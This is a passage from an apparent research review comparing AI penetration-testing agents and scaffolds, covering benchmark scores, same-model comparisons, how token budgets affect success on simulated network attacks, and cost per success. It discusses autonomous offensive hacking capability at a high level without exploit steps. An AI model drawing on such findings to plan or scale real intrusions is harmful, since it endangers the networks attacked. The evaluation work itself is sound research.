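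PentestGPT v2's one failure among the 13 practice machines shows what can go wrong with a rule for giving up. The machine used a custom communication protocol with no public documentation. The agent correctly identified the service, but its first attempts to probe it failed and the model couldn't estimate how many steps were left. The agent therefore judged the route very difficult and dropped it, although it was the right one. As Deng and colleagues acknowledge, their estimates can't distinguish a dead end from a problem that is new. An agent slower to give up would probably have used more of its budget there, but it would have had some chance of success.

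### Losing track between stages

Five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, reviewed 111 experimental studies covering a wider range of systems. Markovic (2026) summarises their findings in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*. Agents can often handle the separate stages of a test, but they lose track of machines, accounts, passwords and connections when they move from one stage to the next. They act on outdated information or attach information to the wrong machine or account. The reviewers traced most failures in moving between machines to an outdated picture of the network, which included passwords that no longer worked or routes that no longer existed.

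A permanent record might help an agent that has forgotten a password, but an agent with an outdated password already has a record, and that record is wrong. The review therefore supports keeping better records more clearly than keeping more of them. The reviewers also propose a design for an agent that covers every stage, but nobody has yet tested it as a working system.

The review cites a 31% success rate for complete tests from PentestEval, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues built from 12 vulnerable web systems modelled on real incidents. A fixed set of tools gathered the initial information about each target. Security experts wrote the correct answers for the later stages, so Yang and colleagues could score nine models on each of those stages separately.

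The models did worst at choosing which weakness to attack next. They averaged 0.25 on a scale where 1 means complete agreement with the experts. Ranking the weaknesses by their standard severity scores did about as well. The models tended to judge each weakness on its own and miss that one had to be exploited before another. In one case, GPT-4o failed to see that it needed unauthorised access before it could run code on the server. An attack graph consists of these dependencies, so this failure is some of the best evidence for giving an agent one.

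The same models were fairly good at correcting mistakes. When they saw the error message from a faulty attack script or command, they got it to run within five tries in about 60% of cases, though it could run without an error and still not have the intended effect. The scores for the two stages measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, both sides in this debate might have predicted the pattern, in which trial and error works quite well for repairing a step but does little to help the models choose one.

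For whole attacks, Yang and colleagues ran each system three times on each of the 12 targets, always with GPT-4o:

| System | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| PentestGPT, with experts carrying out its suggestions | 39% |
| PentestGPT, automated | 31% |
| Fixed sequence of stages | 31% |
| VulnBot | 6% |
| PentestAgent | 3% |

The 31% describes two systems running on a model from 2024, so it should not be read as the current state of the art. The comparison between systems is more informative. The fixed sequence could not go back or change course, yet it did far better than two systems with teams of specialised agents. Yang and colleagues found that the failed systems often jumped from a general plan to direct attacks without recording how the evidence led to the choice of attack. They suggest that the task tree may explain why PentestGPT did better.

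The researchers also tested how much each stage mattered by supplying the experts' answers. The fixed sequence succeeded in 50% of runs when given the correct list of weaknesses, and in 67% when given the experts' choice of what to attack. Better decisions would therefore have helped a great deal, but a third of runs still failed with the experts' choice because the model also had to write an attack that worked.

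The results for Incalmo are more encouraging. According to Markovic, it reached the target in 37 of 40 simulated environments with several machines, while the best rival did so in 3. That difference is far too large to be luck, but record-keeping can't explain all of it, because Incalmo also works out the exact commands for the model. The gap may also be smaller now, because at least one newer model can sometimes succeed without Incalmo.

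### Wrong records, extra work and who ran the tests

The more an agent relies on its record, the more damage a wrong entry can do. Some wrong entries come from the agent itself. The review found that agents often accept plausible output as proof that an action worked and pass the mistake on to other agents. Sharing one graph would make this worse, because every agent would plan from the same false fact.

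Intentest guards against this by accepting only facts that an agent has tested on the target, but it then treats those facts as permanent. This is safe in a puzzle, where very little changes during an attempt. On a company network, an administrator may change a password an hour after the agent has verified it. The graph would still list the old password as valid, whereas an agent with no record would try the login again and discover the change.

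Defenders can also plant false entries with a honeypot, a decoy service that looks vulnerable so as to attract attackers and reveal what they are doing. Deng and colleagues concede that PentestGPT v2 can't tell a convincing honeypot from a real weakness. Its ratings of evidence give some protection against hallucinated findings, but a good decoy produces real output and would earn a high rating. The agent would then commit to it with more confidence than an agent that kept no ratings.

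Keeping a record also uses tokens, because the agent has to update it, search it and put the relevant parts back into the model's context. PentestGPT v2 needed 18% more calls to the model on GOAD than the older systems did on average, but 23% fewer on XBOW because it wasted less effort. Whether the extra calls are worth paying for depends on how many more attacks succeed.

The most serious reason for caution is that the people who designed these systems also ran the tests. Deng and colleagues ran the older systems with default settings and accept that the original developers might have got better results by tuning them. They also used a separate copy of GOAD to study how well models estimate distance and cope with a full context window, so GOAD was not an entirely fresh test of the finished system. PentestEval, in which PentestGPT came first, isn't fully independent either, because its corresponding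 author, Gelei Deng, led the work on both versions of PentestGPT.

A rival system's score can depend heavily on the test set-up. PentestAgent was the strongest of the older systems on XBOW in the tests by Deng and colleagues, with 61%. It came last in the tests by Wang and colleagues, solving 3 of 34 puzzles, and last again in PentestEval, with one successful run out of 36. All three studies used web targets, but the specific targets and the models differed. Wang and colleagues also had to replace the tool that PentestAgent used to look up known flaws, because that tool's developers had retired it. Since the same system can rank as the best of the older designs in one study and the worst in two others, a new design's lead over its rivals is weak evidence that its record or plan made the difference.

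## Whether added structure helps when the model is the same

A new penetration testing system often uses a newer model than its rivals did, so its score combines the effects of the design and the model. *AWE* (Jaswal and Baghel, 2026) illustrates this attribution problem by comparing its web-testing system with an older one, MAPTA. AWE solved 51.9% of the XBOW puzzles against MAPTA's published 76.9%, but AWE ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and MAPTA on GPT-5, so the two scores don't show which design is better.

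Happe and Cito point out in *Cochise* that published systems bundle together choices of model, prompts, tools and budget, which makes it hard to tell what a system gained over a simple agent. To address this, researchers have several times compared different scaffolds using the same model. On short tasks, security-specific structure has brought modest gains or none over a strong plain agent. It seems to help more on networks with many machines, but the comparisons there are less evenly matched.

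### Older designs with a better model

In their study of failed runs, Deng and colleagues gave the same five older systems several different models. These are the XBOW scores with two of them, each the best of three trials:

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 27% | 42% |
| AutoPT | 28% | 40% |
| PentestAgent | 34% | 49% |
| Cochise (early version) | 34% | 43% |
| VulnBot | 39% | 45% |

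Every system improved with the newer model, and the range of scores narrowed from 27–39% to 40–49%. VulnBot, which scored highest with GPT-4o, gained 6 points, while PentestGPT, which scored lowest, gained 15. Deng and colleagues conclude that these designs mostly made up for the weaknesses of older models. For instance, splitting a test among specialised agents helped models that were bad at following long instructions, which newer models follow much better.

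The gap between the best and worst systems narrowed by only a quarter, from 12 percentage points to 9. Deng and colleagues report a larger fall, from 44% to 22.5%, because they divide the gap by the lowest score. The gap did not keep falling. It was 11 points when they retested four of the systems with GPT-5.2, with the best results ranging from 50% to 61%. On the 13 practice machines, they report that the gap shrank from two machines to one, but this leaves out Cochise, which took control of only four machines with GPT-5, while VulnBot took eight.

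Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 raised scores by 11 points on average, almost as much as the 12 points that had separated the best design from the worst. Someone who introduced a mediocre design together with a new model could therefore have reported a record score.

### A plain agent as the control

In July 2026 Dhakal and colleagues used XBOW to try to separate the effect of added structure from the effect of the model. They argue that a new design should have to beat a strong plain agent running the same model, because beating older security systems proves little.

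They ran three general coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Pi, on all 104 puzzles with GPT-5. Before each attempt, their software planted a new random flag, so a model couldn't score by recalling a flag from its training data. The software capped each attempt at $0.75 and counted a puzzle as solved only if the agent's output contained the new flag. Each agent attempted the full set twice. Codex solved 70 puzzles both times, OpenCode solved 57 and 54, and Pi solved 58 and 46.

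Dhakal and colleagues then compared Codex, the strongest of the three, with the published scores of two purpose-built systems, matching the models as closely as they could:

| Purpose-built system | Model | Published score | Codex, average of two passes | Codex, combined over two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPTA | GPT-5 | 76.9% | 67.3% | 77.9% |
| PentestGPT v2 | GPT-5.2 | 85% | 79.8% | 88.5% |

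On single attempts, the purpose-built systems led, MAPTA by 9.6 points and PentestGPT v2 by 5.2. PentestGPT v2's real lead is probably smaller, because its 85% was the best of three trials. Its average was 83%, only about three puzzles ahead of Codex. Luck could easily produce a difference of that size. With GPT-5.2, Codex solved 18 puzzles in only one of its two passes, and that much variation typically moves a pass's total by about three puzzles. MAPTA's lead of ten puzzles is harder to explain by luck.

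Changing the model made a bigger difference than either design. Plain Codex averaged 92.3% with GPT-5.5, which was 25 points above its GPT-5 score and slightly above the 91% PentestGPT v2 reached in its best trial with Claude Opus 4.5. The budget cap also rose with each new model, which makes the comparison less clear, but GPT-5.5 solved 89 of the 104 puzzles within the original $0.75 cap.

A purpose-built system also comes with its own instructions about security work, so Dhakal and colleagues tested whether instructions alone would help Codex, and they seemed to make it worse. With a detailed security prompt for each task, Codex with GPT-5 solved 64 and 58 puzzles in two passes, down from 70 by default. With security instructions that applied to the whole session, it solved 60 and 68. Both versions used more tokens than the default. Two passes are too few to show that the session-wide instructions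 actually lowered performance, but there is no sign here that telling a capable coding agent to act as a penetration tester improves its results.

### Two attempts against one

The last column of the table gives a combined rate, whereas the published scores are single-attempt rates, so the column doesn't show that Codex beat both purpose-built systems.

With GPT-5, Codex solved 59 puzzles in both passes and another 22 in only one. It therefore solved about 70 in a single pass (59 plus half of the 22), while the combined rate counts all 81. Extra attempts can raise a combined rate but not lower it, so MAPTA would very likely have scored above 76.9% with a second pass.

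If an agent has a probability *p* of solving a puzzle in one attempt, and attempts are independent, the probability that it solves the puzzle at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A second attempt raises the probability from 50% to 75% for a puzzle the agent solves half the time, but changes nothing for one it always or never solves. If Codex had had the same 67.3% chance on every puzzle, it would have been expected to solve 89% of them at least once in two passes. It actually solved 77.9%, because it solved most puzzles either reliably or hardly ever. Repetition therefore helps mainly with puzzles that an agent solves only some of the time.

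The combined rate does show how much of a purpose-built system's lead a plain agent could make up by trying again. On XBOW, a second pass made up all of it. But a puzzle's flag shows immediately which attempt worked, whereas on a client's network someone would have to check the findings from every attempt, and the false alarms would add up along with the successes.

### What MAPTA's lead consists of

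MAPTA achieved its lead with a single agent, although the full system has several. *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (David and Gervais, 2025) describes a coordinator that plans the work, other agents that carry it out, and one that checks each finding by performing the attack. But David and Gervais used only the coordinator on XBOW, because the puzzles were simple enough for one agent. Dhakal and colleagues list multiple agents among MAPTA's components, but the score they compare with Codex came from the coordinator alone, running commands and scripts in a setup not far from a plain agent.

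Other differences may explain much of MAPTA's lead. MAPTA used GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting, which lets the model think more before acting, while Codex used a medium setting. MAPTA also received each puzzle's description, which occasionally hinted at the weakness. Dhakal and colleagues acknowledge that the two systems' effort and budgets were unequal, so the 9.6 points are best read as an upper estimate of how much MAPTA's design helped on these puzzles.

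The choice of control matters just as much, because plain agents vary widely in ability even when they use the same model. If Dhakal and colleagues had used Pi, which averaged 50%, MAPTA would have led by 27 points instead of 10. OpenCode and Pi often stopped exploring sooner on puzzles they failed, so they had fewer chances to recover from an early dead end.

The same problem affects the evidence for PentestGPT v2. Its four older rivals reached at most 61% with GPT-5.2, and the basic agent to which Deng and colleagues added their components scored 54%. Codex averaged almost 80% with the same model. PentestGPT v2 therefore scored 31 points higher than the basic agent, but only 3 to 5 points higher than Codex. Broken puzzles can't explain the rivals' low scores, because PentestGPT v2 solved most of the same set. A more likely explanation for their gap with Codex is that Codex is a mature product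 designed around OpenAI's own models, and so already has a good deal of general structure. Its results show that an agent can do well on XBOW without security-specific structure, but they are much weaker evidence about whether an agent could do well with no structure at all.

The study by Dhakal and colleagues has other limits. They compared Codex with published scores and didn't rerun either purpose-built system. About 40 of the puzzles needed repairs before they would run, so the copies differed between studies. The puzzles are also public, so a model may remember how one works, even though random flags stop it from reciting an old answer. Newer models have had more opportunity to learn how the puzzles work, so memory could explain some of the apparent gain from a better model.

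XBOW is also becoming too easy to show whether added structure helps. With GPT-5.5, Codex left only eight puzzles unsolved in each pass, so even a much better design could solve at most eight more. More realistic targets leave much more room for improvement. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave Codex with GPT-5.5 the addresses of 15 real web applications containing 110 weaknesses. The agent had to find the vulnerable pages itself, and it successfully attacked 16.1% of the weaknesses. With more specific hints, it successfully attacked 33.0%. A record of which pages an agent had explored could plausibly help more there than on a puzzle that takes one to three steps.

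### Other same-model tests on short tasks

Two further studies held the model fixed, and neither gives much support to elaborate designs on small targets. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran one model in five scaffolds on 33 Cybench puzzles. They chose a mid-range model because a top model would have solved the easier puzzles in any scaffold, hiding the differences between them.

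| Scaffold | Type | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | General coding agent | 15 |
| Codex | General coding agent | 15 |
| Mistral Vibe | General coding agent | 10 |
| GCAI | Security agent | 10 |
| CAI | Security agent | 7 |

Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, the company that develops CAI, so they had no obvious reason to want their own scaffold to come last. But CAI had a strict limit on money and rounds, which may have kept it from solving some puzzles.

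The researchers conclude instead from the table that a mixture of scaffolds works best. Four scaffolds running side by side solved 17 puzzles between them without communicating, and 19 when they could post findings to a shared record. Few other tests compare agents with and without a shared record while keeping the rest of the system much the same, so the result deserves attention, but a difference of two puzzles in a single set of runs could be chance.

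*Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared five ways of organising agents on 20 programs built for the study, each with 15 to 44 lines of code and one main weakness. Each arrangement had 120 runs across three models, with the same prompts and tools. In half of the runs the agents could read the source code, and in the other half they saw only what an outsider would see. A run counted as a success if the agents found the weakness and an automatic check confirmed the attack.

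| Arrangement | All runs | Without source code |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50.8% | 33.3% |
| Three independent agents, best result kept | 64.2% | 53.3% |
| Three agents that vote on the likeliest weakness | 45.8% | 25.0% |
| Central planner directing specialists | 36.7% | 20.0% |
| Central planner plus a second line of attack | 51.7% | 31.7% |

In the best arrangement, three agents worked without coordinating and the system kept the strongest result. Its advantage is much like that of giving one agent several attempts and counting a task as solved if any of them succeeds. The arrangement also cost more than twice as much per success as one agent.

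The central planner's poor result is only limited evidence against planning in general. The planner ranked possible weaknesses, but the specialists tested only the top one, while the single agent worked down its list until an attack succeeded. In this case the planner did worse than trial and error because it committed to its first guess, a fault that PentestGPT v2's planner is supposed to prevent. The programs were also only a few dozen lines long, which left an agent very little to remember or plan.

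### Networks with many machines

Advocates of structure expect it to help on larger networks, and the same-model results there do look better for them. PentestGPT v2 compromised more than twice as many GOAD machines as its rivals did with the same models, though those rivals did not include a strong plain coding agent. *Incalmo* (2025) reports that its system succeeded on 37 of 40 simulated networks, while an agent with a command line and expert-written prompts succeeded on only 3. Incalmo also succeeded on most of the networks with small models such as Claude Haiku 3.5, so the scaffold made more difference there than model size did.

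Happe and Cito's results with *Cochise* suggest that agents may need little added structure. The current version has only 630 lines of code. A planner keeps a task tree and gives one job at a time to an executor, which works by trial and error and starts each job with an empty memory. With either Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Opus 4.7, Cochise took over all three of GOAD's domains in three of five runs. PentestGPT v2, a far larger system, never took over the machine that controls the main domain. But it used older models, so again the difference could come from the models rather than the structure.

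In pilot runs on the same network, Happe and Cito also tried mini-SWE-agent, a minimal coding agent that doesn't manage a long record of its work. It broke in but didn't get much further. They treat this as an observation about one scaffold and one model at one time.

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested their own system, ARTEMIS, against Codex and CyAgent, the simple agent from the Cybench study, on a real university network of about 8,000 machines. All three used GPT-5. ARTEMIS has a supervisor that keeps a task list and notes, hands work to other agents and has a separate component check the findings. It can also summarise its progress, clear its context and carry on. Each valid finding earned points for its severity and for the technical skill it required.

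| Scaffold, all with GPT-5 | Findings submitted | Share valid | Severity | Technical complexity | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 11 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex | 7 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent | 5 | 80% | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

On short Cybench puzzles, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% and CyAgent, using the same model, solved 45.9%, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. The contrast with ARTEMIS's score on the university network fits the view that structure matters more as the task gets longer.

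ARTEMIS's lead over Codex should be discounted somewhat, however, because about four-fifths of it came from technical complexity, which Lin and colleagues chose to reward more heavily than an ordinary penetration test would. The two were nearly level in severity, which is closer to what a client cares about. A second version of ARTEMIS, which used a mixture of Claude, Gemini and other OpenAI models, scored 95.2. Changing the models therefore moved ARTEMIS's score by 42 points, compared with its lead of about 15 over Codex.

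Structure built for one kind of network may not suit another. Incalmo did very well on its own simulated networks, but at the university it got stuck in early reconnaissance and found nothing. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its rigid plan of tasks. MAPTA and Claude Code also found nothing, but only because they refused the task, so their results don't show how well they plan.

The biggest difficulty in comparing the agents is that they ran for very different lengths of time. Lin and colleagues scored the first ten hours of ARTEMIS's work, while Codex stopped on its own in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours. ARTEMIS could keep going partly because its structure was designed for long sessions. But a much simpler scaffold could have kept Codex working for the same ten hours by restarting it each time it stopped and telling it what it had already found. The study didn't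 include that comparison, so it can't show how much of ARTEMIS's lead over Codex came from better planning and how much from working about thirty times as long.

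## Whether a failed run shows lack of ability or too small a budget

Most failed runs leave unclear whether the agent was unable to do the task or ran out of tokens, steps or time on a route that would have worked. Codex's early stop on the university network is an extreme case of this uncertainty.

Deng and colleagues expect some planning failures to persist even with better models, because an agent that misjudges its routes will waste a larger budget too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) worries that evaluators will set a small budget and mistake the resulting score for the limit of the model's ability. PentestGPT v2 had a planning failure when it gave up on the right route into one practice machine, and a budget failure when it ran out of tokens on GOAD's fifth machine.

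### Running the agent for longer

The obvious way to check whether the budget was too small is to raise it and see whether the agent succeeds. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, set a very high token cap and recorded how many tokens each successful attempt used. From this one set of long runs, they could plot the share of attempts that had succeeded by 1 million tokens, 10 million tokens or any other budget below the cap. The results for small budgets are approximate, because an agent that knew its budget was small might have worked differently.

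If the curve of success rate against budget is still rising at the cap, at least some of the runs that failed at smaller budgets stopped too early. If the curve is flat, the agent may lack the ability, but McFadyen and colleagues point out that a limit on turns or poor handling of the context window can also flatten it.

In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published a check of this kind on hacking tasks. Each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI's software also summarised the older parts of long records.

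According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability. Older models also gained from larger budgets, but less.

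AISI concedes that it ran too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely, and that it can't say how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model. But the older and newer models used the same type of scaffold, so the difference in their results probably comes from the models.

### Growth with the logarithm of the budget

AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, which means that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points:

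success rate ≈ *a* + *b* × log₂(budget)

Here *b* is the number of percentage points that one doubling adds, and *a* sets the starting level. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or a little over 5 points per doubling. Going from 2 million to 4 million tokens would add about 5 points, and so would going from 32 million to 64 million, which takes 16 times as many extra tokens.

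This pattern supports AISI's argument, because testing has not yet found the limit of a model whose curve is still rising. But a tester can't rely on budget alone, because the price doubles with each further gain. At some point, a task that the agent could solve in principle would cost more than anyone would pay.

The pattern also has to end somewhere, since no success rate can pass 100%. McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as levelled off if, over the last doubling before the cap, it was gaining less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. None of the ten models tested on AISI's 71 security puzzles had levelled off by 50 million tokens. However, even a model that gained only two points for ten times the tokens would count as still improving.

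### The Last Ones

Short puzzles don't show whether extra budget helps with a long attack, so AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. According to the news site The Decoder, it has around 20 machines in four sub-networks. The agent starts inside the network with no login details and has to complete 32 steps, stealing passwords and moving between machines, to reach a protected database.

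In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. Since the budget was the same, this improvement came from the models.

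Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps by up to 59%. An operator can get this gain by spending more money, without any technical skill. Adding 59% to Opus 4.6's 9.8 steps would give 15.6, which is consistent with the average of 16 that AISI later published for that model.

The best single attempt completed 22 of the 32 steps, which Folkerts and colleagues estimated would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. The last ten steps therefore account for more than half of the work, so the average number of steps completed makes an agent look closer to finishing than it is.

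In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, it succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, not much better than Opus 4.6.

Opus 4.6 completed about six more steps with ten times the tokens, and Mythos Preview completed about six more than Opus 4.6 when both had 100 million tokens. If Opus 4.6 kept improving at the same rate, it would need about a billion tokens per attempt to match Mythos Preview's average. Whether its failures at 100 million tokens show a lack of ability or too small a budget therefore depends partly on how much the tester can spend.

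The April post also says that a human would need 20 hours, not the 14 given in the paper. Both estimates cover the same 32 steps, so AISI most likely revised its figure between the paper and the post. The post refers readers to the paper for details but doesn't mention the difference. The 43% increase matters little when comparing budgets that differ tenfold.

AISI soon had better results. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten, up from two of ten in AISI's first report on that model. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish these models reliably, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. The Last Ones is also no longer AISI's hardest range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*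 (2026) reports that those two models solved a harder one in every completed run.

The cause of a failed run can be unclear. Another AISI range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it, but AISI warned that this didn't show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck earlier, in the ordinary computer network. The newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts.

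The scaffold is the most important detail for the dispute over structure. AISI used a standard loop of reasoning and acting, with security tools and a summary to replace old text, but no attack tree or knowledge graph. A strong model in a simple loop can therefore carry an attack through 32 steps and about 20 machines, which is better evidence for the generalists than anything from XBOW. A planner might still have helped, since Mythos Preview failed seven times out of ten and AISI didn't test the same model with one.

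### Human time and the tokens a task needs

A fixed cap may affect some tasks much more than others. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, researchers compared how long a skilled human would need for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. They had 78 security puzzles of their own and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. In both sets, longer tasks needed more tokens, and the relationship was roughly a power law:

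tokens needed ≈ *c* × (human time)^*k*, with *k* between about 0.7 and 1.0

Here *c* is a constant. A task that takes a human twice as long needs twice as many tokens when *k* is 1, and about 1.6 times as many when *k* is 0.7. AISI counted only the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each task, so it suspects that this minimum comes mainly from the work itself rather than from wasteful agents.

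If that is right, a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones fits this account, since no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a cap of 10 million, no model would have completed it, even those that could finish with a larger budget. The relationship would also help explain the logarithmic growth. If the tasks in a test vary widely in length, each doubling of the budget gives agents enough tokens to complete another batch of them.

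AISI says that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long task. These figures are best treated as a loose illustration, because they rise faster than AISI's formula allows. A 40-hour week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, so if a one-minute task uses 5,000 tokens, the formula gives 12 million for a week-long task, even with *k* at 1.0.

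AISI's results also help show how much of the problem is the cap. AISI measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human time, that it can complete with a given reliability, here 80%. Raising the cap twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, increased one model's time horizon sixfold, from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the best models as a group, it rose sevenfold, from about 2 hours to 14. If tokens were the only obstacle, the formula implies that agents should have managed tasks at least 20 times as long.

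Results under the small cap therefore considerably understated ability, but many of the remaining failures must have had another cause. The 14-hour figure is uncertain, because the longest task in the suite took 12 hours at the time of AISI's post on the speed of progress.

That post provides a second test, with six AISI puzzles that would each take a human more than eight hours. Scaled down from The Last Ones, the formula suggests that an eight-hour task needs at least 12 million tokens. Yet Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the cap of 2.5 million. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

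GPT-5.5's sixth puzzle is a very clear case of failure through lack of budget. The other results show that the number of tokens a task needs isn't fixed, and AISI accepts that it may fall as models improve, so a cap that is too low for one model may be more than enough for the next. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of the puzzles and relied on estimates for the rest.

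Another problem with using the formula to set a budget is that it includes only tasks that some agent has solved, so it can't show whether an unsolved task needs more tokens or a better model. The caps also distort the pattern at the highest token counts, because a task that needs 200 million tokens can't appear in data from attempts that stop at 50 million.

AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token cap to track progress because, without it, the newest models solve so many of the puzzles that their time horizons can't be calculated. The cap lowers scores and also makes progress look slower. For models released over roughly the past year, AISI found that the growth trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models gain more from extra budget.

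### When more tokens don't help

Until late 2025, the assumption behind small budget caps was mostly right. AISI says that many earlier models levelled off quickly because they lost track of their work, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long tasks. Deng and colleagues found something similar when they sorted failed runs by cause. Their diagnosis may therefore have been correct for the models of the time, but some of the planning failures have since become less common without any special planner.

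The Decoder describes GPT-4o's curve on The Last Ones as flattening early, but AISI ran that model only up to 10 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a more informative case because it had up to 100 million. McFadyen and colleagues found that its progress levelled off within that budget and concluded that it had probably reached the limit of its ability.

The newer version of Mythos Preview levelled off at a high average, but short of all 32 steps. AISI had said in April that the earlier version was still improving at 100 million tokens. The newer version's average may have levelled off partly because finished attempts can't add any more steps. But the unfinished attempts had apparently stopped making much progress too, so extra tokens would probably have helped them little.

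An attempt can stop progressing because the agent never recovers from an early mistake. In the AISI and Irregular study, the cost per success fell as the budget grew and then rose, as agents spent more on attempts that were already lost. Starting afresh may be a better use of the money. McFadyen and colleagues tested this on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, by comparing one attempt of 10 million tokens with ten attempts of 1 million each. The single attempt succeeded 66% of the time, and at least one of the ten succeeded 72% of the time.

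That advantage shrank with newer models, and for Opus 4.6 the single long attempt did better. This may be because newer models more often notice and recover from mistakes without a restart.

Outside security, the effect of a larger budget varies a lot. McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget on five other benchmarks from the upper end of what evaluators normally allow. These are the average gains across six models:

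| Benchmark | Type of task | Budget raised from | To | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

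The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the usual budgets were already high. When AISI started from 1 million tokens instead, a tenfold increase raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. HealthBench is stronger counter-evidence, because performance barely changed when the budget grew more than 600-fold.

AISI suggests that extra budget helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. This is often possible in penetration testing, since a login either works or fails. But checking was easier in AISI's security tests than it would be in a test for a client, because the software reported whether the agent had completed the task. McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of feedback on Humanity's Last Exam, where letting models submit repeated answers added 25 points when they learned whether each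 answer was right, and only 9 when they didn't.

METR (2026), in a note that discusses AISI's findings, is more cautious about extra spending in general. It assumes that on most present-day tasks an agent's returns diminish faster than a human's, though it accepts that this could change. If this assumption holds, a large budget would favour a human tester over an agent, even where both kept making progress.

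Evaluators can also look at how a failed attempt ended to judge whether a larger budget might have helped. McFadyen and colleagues stopped an attempt when the model had submitted essentially the same answer at least three times in a row. Among failed attempts where the model knew its answers were wrong, 39% on TerminalBench ended because the tokens ran out. On SWE-Bench Pro the figure was about 1%, and nearly all the others ended in repetition. More tokens might have rescued some of the TerminalBench attempts, but a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer needs a different approach. McFadyen and colleagues left the security tasks out of this count, so we don't know how many of AISI's failed attacks ran out of tokens and how many ended in repetition.

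## What a success costs and where the money goes

An agent that runs out of tokens and an agent that keeps repeating a wrong answer fail in different ways, but somebody pays for both attempts. Cost per success takes these payments into account. To calculate it, divide the total cost of all attempts, failed ones included, by the number of successes. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, an operator can expect (1 − *p*)/*p* failures for every success, so:

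cost per success = *s* + *f* × (1 − *p*)/*p*

Here *s* is the average cost of a successful attempt and *f* is the average cost of a failed one.

When successes are rare, *s* has little effect on the total cost per success. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, which proposed the measure for evaluating AI models, describes a security challenge that a model solved in 1.7% of attempts. A successful attempt cost $2.87, but there were about 58 failures for each success, at about $3.83 each, which brought the total cost per success to $224. In a second challenge, with a success rate of 4.16%, a successful attempt cost $7.15, but the total cost per success, including failures, was $965.

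Irregular argues that evaluators should treat both challenges as practically solved, because many attackers could afford these sums. But the sums are averages, and an unlucky operator would pay far more. At a success rate of 1%, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and it takes about 300 to reach 95%. Estimates based on rare successes are also unreliable. One success in 24 attempts gives a rate of about 4.16%. If the $965 figure came from that count, a second success would have roughly halved it.

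The same gap appears in searches for unknown flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a thousand runs in which Anthropic's model searched the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, a figure that they say "only makes sense with full hindsight". All thousand runs together cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The cost per success was therefore nearly $20,000 if only the most serious flaw counts, or a few hundred dollars if all the findings count.

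### Why the cost falls and then rises

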